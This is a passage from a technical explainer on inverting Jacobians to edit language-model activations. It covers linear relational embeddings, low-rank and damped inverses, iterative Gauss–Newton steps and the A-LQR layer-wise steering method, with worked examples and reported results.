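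Stars and constellations again stand out in their results. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when given five examples, but only 44 per cent of edits succeeded. These pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average. So a model can recall a rare fact without storing it in a form that a single matrix can capture. Merullo and colleagues could not retrain the models on altered data, so frequency may not be the cause. They also chose the layer by edit success, as Hernandez and colleagues had done.

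Rohweder and colleagues propose instead that linearity depends mostly on how strongly the subject alone evokes the attribute. For each type of subject, such as countries, they averaged Jacobians from the neutral prompt "… is known for". They applied these averages to the difference between one subject's activation and those of others of its type, and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to a specific question about that subject. Although this procedure uses no information about the relation, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. On this view, the relation between countries and capitals is linear because a country's activation already evokes its capital, while a person's activation seldom evokes their father's name.

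The prediction was weaker in the other six models tested, with a correlation of only 0.43 in GPT-J. In GPT-J and one of the Qwen models, the logit lens predicted faithfulness better. Some failures may also have little to do with linearity, since an LRE can't find the right occupation if the activation represents the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because the activation represented Thommessen, a law firm known for work on whistleblowing.

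### When two relations share a matrix

Rohweder and colleagues also tested what the matrix and the constant in an LRE each contribute, which matters for editing. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, then fitted one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map gave the right answer for 12 countries. When they replaced its matrix with the one from the largest-city map, it still gave the correct capital for 12. The constant alone gave no correct capitals. It seems that the matrix supplies information about the particular country, while the constant determines which attribute the map returns.

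In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues found a similar overlap by applying each relation's map to the subjects of other relations. Three maps, for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and character traits, were nearly interchangeable, each scoring around 0.65 on the others' subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that such maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

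Suppose the maps for capitals and largest cities have the same matrix W and differ only in their constants. An edit Δs then changes the predicted final activation by WΔs for both questions. An edit that changes the model's answer for Australia's capital would tend to change its answer for the largest city too, and no choice of Δs could avoid this as long as the linear approximation holds. Neither group tested this, since both decoded the output of their maps directly and never put an edited activation back into a model.

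### When the Jacobian misses a linear relation

A relation may be linear even if its LRE scores poorly, because averaging a few Jacobians may give a poor estimate of the right map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared LREs with linear probes trained on thousands of sentences to reproduce the model's answer probabilities. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on questions about a sentence's language, tense, truth and subjectivity. On tense, the probes matched both models' answers closely, but the LREs did not. The two methods performed about equally well only on truth. The probes were also faster, taking about 40 minutes per relation for all layers, while an LRE took about 30 minutes for a single layer.

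The comparison isn't entirely even, since the two methods needed different prompts. A trained probe can also pick up information in an activation that the model doesn't use for its answer, and inverting such a probe might have no effect. Only an edit could test this, and Valer and colleagues leave steering to future work.

Linear relations may also make it easier for a model to invent answers, because a linear map returns something for any subject. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about made-up subjects, such as the constellation of a star called Bolo-03459. They measured linearity using maps fitted by regression. The models gave an answer, instead of responding that the answer was unknown, more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across 15 relations. The constellation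 relation is highly linear, with a score of 0.92 compared with 0.62 for company CEOs, although it was among the hardest to edit in GPT-J. Lu and colleagues did not edit any activations either, and they say such tests would be needed to show that the linear map causes the invented answers.

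## Why a full inverse fails, and how low rank and damping repair it

Hernandez and colleagues used a low-rank inverse, which leaves out the weaker singular directions of their averaged Jacobian, to change a model's representation of a trumpeter into that of a guitarist. A full inverse uses all the directions and solves the equations exactly, but in practice it gives a worse edit because magnified errors can make up most of the solution.

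### A small error in the target

Suppose J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.01. The true target is (3, 0), so the right edit is (1, 0). Estimation error changes the target slightly, to (3, 0.1). The full inverse divides each component by its singular value, so the edit becomes (3/3, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10), which is about ten times too long and almost entirely in the wrong direction.

The worst case depends on the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A matrix with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned. Here the condition number is 300, so a 3.3 per cent error in the target can become a 1,000 per cent error in the edit, and in this example it does.

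If J described the model perfectly, the mistake would do little harm, since ten units along the weak direction would change the output by only 0.1. But the linearization is reliable only for short edits, and this one is long. J may also underestimate how strongly the model responds to the weak direction. If the true strength is 0.5, the edit changes the output by 5 along that direction, more than the intended change of 3.

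Small singular values also have the largest relative errors. By Weyl's inequality, if the error in J has spectral norm at most ε, each estimated singular value is within ε of the true one. With ε = 0.05, an estimate of 3 means the true value is between 2.95 and 3.05, so its reciprocal is accurate to within 2 per cent. An estimate of 0.01 means the true value is between 0 and 0.06, so its reciprocal is at least about 17 and could be arbitrarily large. Ostrow and colleagues combine this inequality with a theorem by Wedin, which shows that the leading singular directions are reliable as a group if the gap between their singular values and the next one is large compared with the error.

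### Truncation and damping

Truncation keeps the r largest singular values and ignores the rest. The low-rank inverse is

J⁺ᵣ = Σᵢ≤ᵣ (1/σᵢ) vᵢuᵢᵀ.

With r = 1, the example gives the edit (1, 0), which is correct.

Damping keeps every direction but penalizes long edits. It chooses δ to minimize

‖Jδ − t‖² + α‖δ‖²,

where α is a positive constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives (JᵀJ + αI)δ = Jᵀt, so

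δ = Σᵢ σᵢ/(σᵢ² + α) (uᵢᵀt) vᵢ.

With α = 0.01, the first component of the example edit is 3 × 3/9.01, or about 1.00, and the second is 0.1 × 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.10. This is close to the right edit. Writing the same solution as Jᵀ(JJᵀ + αI)⁻¹t takes less computation when the target has only a few outputs.

The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a component of the target. The low-rank inverse here drops singular values below a tenth of the largest. The last column gives σ²/(σ² + α), the share of the wanted change that the damped edit would produce if J were exact.

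| Singular value | Full inverse | Low-rank inverse | Damped inverse, α = 0.01 | Share achieved with damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 1% |

The damped factor has a maximum of 1/(2√α), at σ = √α, so with α = 0.01 an error in the target can grow at most fivefold. The damped inverse approaches the pseudo-inverse as α shrinks towards zero, while increasing α shortens the edit and turns it towards Jᵀt, the transposed Jacobian applied to the target.

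*Spectral Steering* (2026) derives the same shares for diffusion models, which generate data such as images by gradually removing noise. Because the share differs between directions, the same Jacobian can work well for one target and badly for another. If a target lies entirely along strong directions, the condition number hardly matters.

Truncation and damping both suppress weak directions, and neither separates a real but weak effect from an error of the same size. *Dirac-Frenkel dynamics with inertia for nonlinearly parametrized solutions of evolution problems* (2026), which concerns numerical solutions of time-dependent equations, calls truncation "even more abrupt" than damping. Truncation keeps the full factor of 1/σ for a direction just above the cutoff and removes a direction just below it.

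Keeping only the top m singular directions in the inverse can cause trouble for edits that take small steps and recompute the Jacobian at each one. Tan and colleagues show that the path of such an edit is well defined only while the m-th singular value stays separated from the next. If the two cross, the inverse suddenly switches to a different direction. Damping changes smoothly, but it also slightly shortens the edit along trusted directions.

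### Rank and edit success

Hernandez and colleagues varied the rank of the inverse on GPT-J. Edit success rose up to a rank of about 256, a sixteenth of the full 4,096, and then fell. They suggest that a lower rank removes meaningful directions, while a higher rank adds noisy ones. Faithfulness also rose at first but stayed level beyond rank 256.

The difference arises because running the map forwards multiplies each component of the subject's activation by a singular value σᵢ, while the inverse divides by σᵢ. In the forward calculation, a direction with an estimated σ of 0.01 contributes almost nothing. If the true value is 0.03, a component of length one changes the output by 0.03 instead of 0.01, which is unlikely to change the top token. In the inverse, the same error means multiplying by 100 instead of 33. A map can therefore predict a model's answers well and still contain thousands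 of directions that make its inverse unusable.

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found a similar peak on Llama-2-7B. Performance was best near rank 200 of 4,096, which discards more than 95 per cent of the directions. They used the low-rank inverse to compute a direction for each answer, such as "located in France", then edited activations by subtracting the old answer's direction and adding the new one's.

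Their result also helps explain what goes wrong at high rank. They rescale every direction to length one and set the size of the edit separately, so an overlong edit can't be the reason for the decline. High rank also made the directions worse at classifying subjects by dot product with the activation, a test that involves no edit. The noisy singular values evidently spoil the direction as well as the length.

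### Too many directions, or too few

Dropping weak directions may also reduce overfitting. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues on models that deliberately answer wrongly, the Jacobians are computed at the questions used to fit the edit, and again at every step. The full inverse reaches its targets on those questions. With 40 questions, it gave an average accuracy of 92 per cent on them but only 61 per cent on new ones. An inverse that kept five directions gave 84 and 85 per cent. Tan and colleagues suggest that the weak directions are specific to the fitted questions. If so, the full inverse overfits, and truncation helps for the same reason that simpler statistical models often predict better.

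Keeping too few directions can be just as costly. Tan and colleagues also tried a rule that sets the rank to the participation ratio,

(Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴,

rounded to a whole number. This ratio is n when there are n equal singular values and close to 1 when a single one dominates. On most of their models the rule did about as well as keeping five directions. On one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, however, it kept fewer than five, and accuracy on new questions averaged 37 per cent over two very different runs. The full inverse reached 92 per cent on the same model. When the edits were fitted to only ten questions, keeping five directions also did worse than the full inverse, at 61 per cent against 78. A low rank is therefore not always the safer choice.

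### Where the errors come from

Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples per relation, the most that fit on one GPU. For most relations, both faithfulness and edit success began to level off after five. The whole matrix may still be inaccurate at that point, because a low-rank inverse never uses the weak directions, where the relative errors are largest.

When the matrix is estimated from a single prompt, the choice of prompt matters a great deal. Chanin and colleagues did this on Llama-2-7B and used the matrix to find the direction for one answer. Edits succeeded 31 per cent of the time when the prompt had that same answer, such as a prompt about a French city for the direction "located in France", and 70 per cent of the time when it had a different answer. They can't explain this, but suspect that examples with different answers act as a kind of regularization.

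Averaging the Jacobian over more examples doesn't help if the model responds differently in different prompts. Suppose the response to a direction is 1 in one prompt and −0.8 in another. The average is 0.1, so the inverse gives an edit of length 10 to change the output by 1. This edit changes the output by 1 on average, as intended, but by 10 in the first prompt, which is far too much, and by −8 in the second, which is the wrong direction. A small singular value in an averaged Jacobian can therefore result from responses that cancel across prompts, even if the model is sensitive to the direction in each one.

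The positions included in the average matter too. Ostrow and colleagues skip the first 16 tokens of each text when fitting their averaged Jacobians, because those positions hold attention sinks, which attract attention largely regardless of their content. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, reports that in early layers, skipping the first 16 tokens improved the average rank of the tokens the matrix should have found from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. The matrix still performed much worse than the logit lens. This test applied the matrix only forwards, where errors in weak directions matter least.

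Chanin and colleagues computed with 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits, so singular values far below a thousandth of the largest may reflect rounding more than the model. *Flat oceans* (2026), a study of the directions in which trained networks can change without affecting their outputs, uses 64-bit numbers to find the rank of a Jacobian. It counts singular values above a billionth of the largest and repeats the count with cut-offs a thousand times higher and lower.

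Numerical precision is a bigger problem with JᵀJ than with J, because the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are the squares of J's singular values. In the example, 3 and 0.01 become 9 and 0.0001, and the condition number rises from 300 to 90,000. A relative cut-off for J's singular values also has to be squared before it is applied to the eigenvalues of JᵀJ.

An edit at the last token of "Miles Davis" may be unable to produce the final activation for Cat Stevens, even though the model produces that activation when given the Cat Stevens prompt. Part of the difference between the two final activations comes from other positions, such as the one that holds "Miles" in one prompt and "Cat" in the other. The activation at "Davis" probably has little influence on this part, which would then lie mostly along weak output directions. A full inverse still includes this part in what it solves for, which results in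 a very large edit. More examples or more precise arithmetic can't remove this error, because it is in the target and not in J.

### The spectrum of an averaged Jacobian

The spectrum of a matrix is its list of singular values, and averaging matrices does not preserve it. Suppose one prompt's Jacobian scales two directions by 3 and 0.01, and another's scales the same directions by 0.01 and 3. Each has a condition number of 300, but their average scales both directions by 1.505 and has a condition number of 1, so it looks safe to invert.

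Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version of this. They start with matrices whose singular values decay exponentially and assign those values to a shared set of directions in random order. As the number of matrices grows, the singular values of their average all converge to the same number. Real Jacobians are not random in this way, but the proof shows that a flat spectrum after averaging does not imply a flat spectrum in any single context.

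They compared real spectra in four open models, using 768 Jacobians per model from 96 texts that included code, poems, contracts and recipes as well as ordinary prose. Each Jacobian ran from the middle of the model to its last layer, one token ahead. They fitted power laws to the spectra, which decline smoothly and so offer no natural cutoff. They analyzed only the hundred largest singular values because the rest might be noise. The models have between 2,304 and 5,120 dimensions, so this leaves out most of the values that a full inverse depends on, and some that a rank-200 inverse would use.

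Another of their measurements supports truncation more directly. They passed the fifty strongest input directions of an averaged Jacobian through individual Jacobians on new texts. The weaker directions among them produced smaller responses, which were also less consistent across contexts and later tokens. This decline was much steeper in the largest model, Qwen3-14B. At least among these fifty, the directions that a low-rank inverse keeps first also have the effects that carry over best to new text.

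Jacobians for single inputs may have simpler structure. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) changes how the gradient is computed so that the Jacobian almost exactly reproduces the model's prediction for one input. In models with up to 70 billion parameters, these Jacobians act in very low-dimensional subspaces, and many of their strongest directions correspond to concepts related to the likely next token. However, they use altered derivatives and describe the map from a whole input sequence, so their low ranks don't show that the Jacobian for an edit at one position has the same rank.

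### Finding the leading directions cheaply

A low-rank inverse doesn't require the full Jacobian. A randomized decomposition finds approximate leading directions using only products with J and its transpose:

1. Draw k random edits and multiply each by J. A random edit contains a little of every input direction, and J amplifies the strong ones most, so the results lie mainly along the leading output directions.
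2. Replace the k results with perpendicular directions that span the same space, and collect them in a matrix Q.
3. Use k backward passes to compute QᵀJ. This matrix has only k rows, so its exact singular value decomposition is cheap, and its singular values approximate the largest ones of J.

Multiplying the results by Jᵀ and then J again before the second step improves the approximation. With singular values of 3 and 1, the first multiplication amplifies the stronger direction 3 times as much as the weaker one, and the extra round raises this ratio to 27 to 1. *Flat oceans* uses this repeated version for its largest layers. It also estimates an upper limit on the singular values still missing, and if that limit is above the cut-off, it reports only a lower bound on the rank.

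For a rank of 200 in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the basic procedure takes about 400 products per prompt, roughly a tenth of the number needed for the full matrix. An averaged Jacobian requires averaging each product over the prompts.

*FishBack* applies the method to two models with eight billion parameters. It decomposes a matrix built from J that measures changes in the output distribution, and keeps 50 directions. To multiply by J, it shifts the activation slightly and measures the change in the output, and it uses a backward pass to multiply by the transpose of J. The calculation takes a few hundred partial runs of the model for each case. *FishBack* then applies damping within the 50 directions, so it uses both repairs.

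### Choosing the rank or the damping

The simplest choice is a fixed rank, such as the 5 used by Tan and colleagues or the 192 used by Chanin and colleagues in their main experiments. Another is to keep every singular value above some fraction of the largest, such as a tenth. The effect of a fixed α depends on the units of the activations. If rescaling the activations doubles all the singular values, α has to quadruple to have the same effect. *FishBack* avoids this problem by setting its damping strength based on the spectrum.

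Weyl's inequality suggests basing the cutoff on the error in J. One could estimate J separately from two halves of the examples, measure how much the estimates differ, and drop the singular values smaller than this difference. This would catch sampling noise but not an unrealistic target. All these rules also rank directions by how far they move the chosen output. If that output is the final activation, a direction can rank highly and still have little effect on the model's token probabilities.

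Hernandez and colleagues instead tuned the rank for each relation on edit success. This weakens their argument that needing no training is an advantage over probes, because tuning the rank makes the inverse partly a fitted method. For several relations, GPT-J completed only about ten pairs correctly, so one lucky edit could raise a trial's score by about ten percentage points, and picking the best of many settings favors those that benefited from such luck.

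Still, the fitting sets only two numbers, a rank and a layer, and these can't specify which direction in a 4,096-dimensional space leads to "guitar". That information comes from the derivatives and the target. Chanin and colleagues also used rank 192 for every relation and both models, and their edits on GPT-J succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Their test was easier, since the new answer only had to become more probable than the old one, and they tuned the size of the edits. But a rank near 200 seems to work across many relations without tuning for each.

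How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone who only wants to change a model's answers can tune the rank freely, provided they test the result on subjects not used for tuning. Someone who wants to show that the model itself uses the linear map should either fix the rank before looking at edit success or run the same search over ranks and layers on a comparison matrix that contains no information about the relation.

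## How far from the starting point the approximation holds

Low-rank inverses and damping keep edits small. How small they must be depends on how quickly the model's actual computation diverges from its linearization. Researchers who call language models locally linear may mean that the linearization at one activation predicts the effect of small edits there, that a single affine map works for many inputs, or that some matrix reproduces the model's output exactly at one input.

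None of these implies the others. The function x + 0.1 sin(100x) never differs from the straight line x by more than 0.1, so that line approximates it well for every input. But its slope varies between −9 and 11, so the slope at any one point is almost useless for predicting where a step will lead. The slope of x², by contrast, predicts small steps well everywhere, but no single line fits the function over a wide range.

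*FishBack* directly supports the claim about small edits. It found that a prediction built from the Jacobian matched the measured change in a model's output distribution. The other two claims call for more caution.

### An exact matrix at one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* obtains its exact matrices by treating the divisor in each normalization step, the attention weights, and the nonlinear gates in the feed-forward layers as constants during differentiation. With these values frozen, only multiplication and addition remain, and differentiation gives a "detached" Jacobian with one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the final activation with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic, but the same calculation with the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce it.

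Exact reconstruction at a single input is a weak requirement, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y regardless of how the model behaves at other inputs.

Freezing the gate in Swish, a function that many feed-forward layers use, can make a computed edit go in the wrong direction. Swish multiplies x by a gate, sigmoid(x), that lies between 0 and 1. At x = −2, the gate is 0.119 and the output is −0.238. Freezing the gate gives a slope of 0.119, which reproduces the output exactly, but the true slope is −0.091. Raising x slightly therefore lowers the output, while the frozen version predicts a rise.

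Normalization has a similar effect. Suppose it divides an activation by its length. If we freeze the length, the resulting matrix reproduces the output, but it also doubles the output when the activation doubles, whereas the true output stays the same. The ordinary Jacobian maps the activation itself to zero, so it correctly gives no change but can't reconstruct the output.

The paper acknowledges that the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different" a short distance away and must be recomputed for every input. It suggests that this matters little because a model only receives the embeddings of actual tokens. Activation edits are an exception because they deliberately move activations to points that no token sequence may produce.

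The paper also tries the detached Jacobian as a steering tool. It takes the matrix for "The Golden Gate" at a later layer, applies it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and blends the result into the new prompt's activation. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper gives only three such examples, and all use the matrix rather than its inverse. They don't show that the matrix can predict the effect of an edit, or that its inverse would be useful.

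### One map for many subjects

A linear relational embedding uses one averaged map for every subject of a relation. Hernandez and colleagues checked whether the averaged Jacobian W has the right slope by comparing pairs of subjects, s₁ and s₂. The actual change in the final activation is the true slope integrated along the straight line from s₁ to s₂, while the map predicts a change of W(s₂ − s₁). They divided the length of the actual change by the component of the predicted change in the same direction.

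If W had the right slope, the ratio would be 1. It averaged 2.5 for athletes and their sports, 3.1 for objects and the categories they belong to, 4.2 for countries and their capitals, and 4.3 for names and the birthplaces they suggest. The model's output therefore changes much faster between subjects than the slopes measured at the subjects imply.

Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalization, which the model applies to both the subject's activation and the final one. Because normalization removes changes of scale, a Jacobian can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. A small example shows how this makes slopes too shallow. Suppose normalization rescales every vector to length one. It leaves the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so the actual change from the first to the second is (−1, 1). The Jacobian at (1, 0) removes the part of the step along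 (1, 0), so it predicts a change of (0, 1). By the same measure as above, the ratio is 2. The slope is steeper along the straight line between the two points because the line passes closer to the origin, where normalization divides by a smaller length.

The correction β multiplies W to compensate for this. In GPT-J, average faithfulness was 43 per cent without it and 59 per cent with β = 2.25. Using a single value is a compromise because the measured ratios range from 2.5 to 4.3. Scaling W also cannot correct an error in direction.

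Hernandez and colleagues also chose β to maximize the agreement between faithfulness and edit success. Across relations, the correlation between the two was 0.58 with β = 1 and 0.84 with β = 2.25. They use the higher figure to argue that relations with faithful maps are also easy to edit, but that figure is partly a result of tuning β.

Hernandez and colleagues leave this correction out of their edits, in effect setting β to 1, because longer edits worked better. They give no derivation for this choice. One likely reason longer edits work better is that the low-rank inverse moves the activation in only a small fraction of its dimensions, so it has to move further in those to outweigh what remains of the original subject. Long edits can also pass the test easily, because the only requirement is that the new answer becomes the top token. The edits' success is therefore much stronger evidence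 that the inverse finds a useful direction than that it finds the right distance.

### Several linear steps instead of one

When one linear step falls short, the obvious remedy is to linearize again from the new position. For example, f(x) = tanh x is an S-shaped function that flattens out as it approaches 1. The starting point is x = 0, where the output is 0, and the target output is 0.9. The slope at 0 is 1, so the linearization gives a step of 0.9. The output at x = 0.9 is only 0.72 because the curve has begun to flatten. The remaining gap is 0.18 and the new slope is 0.49. Dividing the gap by the slope, before rounding, gives a next step of about 0.38.

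| Step | Slope before the step | x after the step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.44 | 0.89 |

The exact answer is x = 1.47. For a single equation this procedure is Newton's method. With several outputs, each step solves a least-squares problem, and the procedure becomes the Gauss–Newton method. Adding damping gives

h ← h + Jᵀ(JJᵀ + αI)⁻¹(y − f(h)),

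where y is the wanted output and J is the Jacobian at the current h. This is the damped inverse from before, applied to whatever gap is left. Optimization software has used this form, the Levenberg–Marquardt method, for decades.

Measuring the gap to the original target at each step brings the output closer to that target. If we instead split the wanted change of 0.9 into two halves and solve for each half without checking the result, the output after two steps is 0.76 rather than 0.86.

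Repeating the step can also move the result further from the target. The same function is nearly flat at x = 1.5, with a slope of 0.18. From there, with a target of 0, the linearization gives a step of −5, which overshoots to −3.5. The curve is even flatter at that point, so the next step is nearly 280 units in the other direction. Damping the steps or limiting their length prevents this but slows progress.

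*Spectral Steering* measured how much the extra steps help in diffusion models. In one test, the goal was to make specified changes to 32 parts of a sound at once. Over 50 trials, a gradient step met all the targets in 4 per cent and one damped inverse step in 82 per cent, while two such steps did so in every trial. Larger changes needed more steps. When generated characters had to reach for a point, one step succeeded in 14 per cent of cases and four steps in 96 per cent. The method is not guaranteed to converge, and each correction can take up to 16 forward and 16 backward derivative passes through the rest of the generator.

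*Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to language models, but on a much simpler function. The function is a probe, a small separate network trained to arrange activations by how uncertain the model is about its next token. When the model is uncertain, they choose a point in the probe's 128-dimensional output space that represents greater confidence and solve for an activation edit that reaches it. They take at most four damped steps, recomputing the Jacobian at each step, which brings the edit to within about 0.0001 of the intended distance on average.

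The inversion is thus almost perfect for the probe, but the edits raised accuracy on mathematics problems by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points across six combinations of model and test. Recomputing the Jacobian does not always make the edits more accurate when the function being approximated is the model itself. On two models with eight billion parameters, *FishBack* made more accurate edits with a fixed Jacobian.

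### Spreading the edit over the layers

Repeated linearization corrects one edit over several runs of the later layers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) describes a method, A-LQR, that instead makes all its corrections within a single run by editing every layer. A-LQR adapts the linear-quadratic regulator, which control engineers have used since the 1960s to keep a system near a target without excessive effort.

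Let zₖ be the activation at the last token position before layer k, and let φₖ be the function that the layer computes. Adding an edit uₖ to the layer's output gives

zₖ₊₁ = φₖ(zₖ) + uₖ.

Skifstad and colleagues linearize each layer around the average activation for texts that show the wanted behavior, such as non-toxic ones. If eₖ is the deviation from the target at layer k, and Aₖ is the layer's Jacobian, then

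eₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖeₖ + uₖ.

The target at each layer is based on a difference of means with length μₖ and unit direction vₖ. The user picks a strength λ, and the projection vₖᵀzₖ should equal λμₖ. The shortfall is gₖ = λμₖ − vₖᵀzₖ. The nearest activation that meets the target is zₖ + gₖvₖ, so the deviation of zₖ from it is eₖ = −gₖvₖ.

The edits should minimize the total cost

e_TᵀQ_Te_T + Σₖ (eₖᵀQₖeₖ + uₖᵀRₖuₖ),

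where T marks the last layer, the matrices Qₖ penalize missing the target, and the matrices Rₖ penalize large edits. Since an edit affects every later layer, the calculation works backwards from the end. Let Sₖ be the matrix for which eₖᵀSₖeₖ is the lowest cost still achievable from a deviation of eₖ. At the last layer, S_T = Q_T. At any earlier layer, the best edit minimizes

(Aₖeₖ + uₖ)ᵀSₖ₊₁(Aₖeₖ + uₖ) + uₖᵀRₖuₖ.

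Setting the derivative to zero gives uₖ = −Kₖeₖ, with the feedback gain

Kₖ = (Sₖ₊₁ + Rₖ)⁻¹Sₖ₊₁Aₖ.

Putting this edit back into the cost gives the matrix needed for the next step backwards:

Sₖ = Qₖ + AₖᵀSₖ₊₁(Aₖ − Kₖ).

In one dimension, suppose a deviation doubles at each of two layers and all the penalties equal 1. The gain is 1.5 at the first layer, where an uncorrected deviation has more layers left to grow through, and 1 at the second. A run that starts one unit short of the target receives edits of 1.5 and 0.5, and ends half a unit short. Without edits, it would end four units short.

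Substituting the shortfall for the deviation gives the edit that A-LQR actually makes:

uₖ = gₖKₖvₖ.

Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once and reuse them for every prompt and every generated token. The edit at each layer therefore has a fixed direction, Kₖvₖ, as with an ordinary steering vector, and only its length depends on the current activation.

### The link to the damped inverse

To see how this relates to a damped inverse, suppose that only the final deviation matters, with penalty q, and that every edit has the same penalty r. Let Jₖ be the product of the layer Jacobians from the edit uₖ to the end, and let t be the wanted change in the final activation. Minimizing the cost then means minimizing

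‖ΣₖJₖuₖ − t‖² + (r/q) Σₖ‖uₖ‖².

This is the damped least-squares problem again, with the edits of all layers stacked into one long vector and a damping constant of r/q. Its solution is

uₖ = Jₖᵀ(ΣⱼJⱼJⱼᵀ + (r/q)I)⁻¹t.

If the layers were exactly linear, the backward recursion would give the same edits. Its advantage is that it gives each edit as a function of the current deviation. If the linearization of layer 5 is slightly wrong, the error appears in the shortfall at layer 6, and the next edit can reduce it.

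A-LQR only approximates this solution. It measures the shortfall along vₖ and ignores deviations in every other direction. It also depends on each layer having roughly the same Jacobian for all prompts.

### How similar the Jacobians are

To test that assumption, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how closely the leading output directions aligned, giving more weight to directions with large singular values. For prompts on arbitrary topics, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts all about clouds, the middle layers scored around 0.5. Other models gave similar results. Jacobians from code, Japanese text and adversarial prompts were still somewhat similar to each other, though less so than Jacobians from prompts of the same kind.

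These scores make it plausible to reuse a layer's Jacobian, but they are less informative about inverting one because they ignore input directions. Two Jacobians could score 1 while responding to different input directions, and an inverse places its edit along those directions. The scores also apply only to single layers. Across twenty layers, modest differences in each layer's Jacobian can produce quite different products, which fits the large variation that Ostrow and colleagues found between individual Jacobians spanning half a model.

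Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. If eₖ now includes the deviation in every direction, then

‖eₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖‖e₁‖ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₖ₎ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (εᵢ + ½Lᵢ‖eᵢ‖²).

Φₖ,ᵢ is the product of the matrices A − K from layer i to layer k − 1, and it carries errors from earlier layers forward. The term εᵢ arises because a sequence of average activations is not a path that the model would follow by itself. Lᵢ measures how sharply layer i curves, and the linearization error grows with the square of the deviation. Errors decay if the edits make the layers shrink deviations faster than curvature adds to them.

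In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured error stayed below the bound at every layer. The bound isn't guaranteed to hold for every prompt, because the values of Lᵢ came from the largest curvature seen in sampled runs, which an unusual prompt could exceed. For Japanese and adversarial prompts, the bound became looser, but the actual error stayed stable. The proof also covers only activations, so a model can meet its target projection at every layer and still write something toxic.

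### Steering results

The most informative baseline for A-LQR uses feedback without Jacobians. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary difference-of-means steering acts as a proportional controller, whose correction is proportional to the current error. Such a controller can settle short of its target. If each layer pushes the activation away from the target by w, and each edit removes a share K of the gap, the gap settles at w/K. The paper therefore adds a term for the accumulated error and another for the error's rate of change, which gives PID control.

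They compute their steering vectors in advance. Skifstad and colleagues built a variant, S-PID, that measures the same shortfalls as A-LQR during the run, so comparing the two nearly isolates the Jacobians' contribution. A-LQR has no term for accumulated error, so a constant disturbance could leave it short of its target too.

The main test, repeated five times, had models continue 1,000 prompts from web text. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic. Skifstad and colleagues did not run activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, on the two largest models.

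| Model | No edit | Activation addition | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | – | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | – | 2.32 | 1.12 |

A-LQR had or tied for the lowest rate on seven of the eight models tested. The text usually became somewhat less natural. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from 6.7 to 8.4 on Llama-3-8B and from 9.0 to 22.4 on Qwen-2.5-3B.

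On questions that invite common misconceptions, A-LQR had the best combined score for truth and informativeness for six of seven models. It raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score from 55 to 85, while S-PID raised it to 79. A-LQR's edits also lowered that model's score on a general knowledge test from 83 to 75.

It is less clear whether the Jacobians explain the advantage over S-PID. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, S-PID removed more toxicity than A-LQR at the same low strength, but its text degraded severely at high strength. A fairer comparison uses settings that leave similar amounts of toxicity. On Qwen-2.5-14B, both methods could remove all toxicity, and A-LQR's text was less repetitive, with 76 per cent of its word pairs distinct against 67 per cent for S-PID. On Gemma-2-9B, S-PID did better, leaving 1.0 per cent of outputs toxic with 63 per cent distinct pairs, while A-LQR left 1.5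 per cent toxic with 56 per cent distinct pairs.

A-LQR also runs more slowly than a plain steering vector. Llama-3-8B generated 34 tokens per second with A-LQR and 48 with activation addition. Storing the gains took 2 gigabytes, although a single behavior would require storing only the vector Kₖvₖ for each layer.

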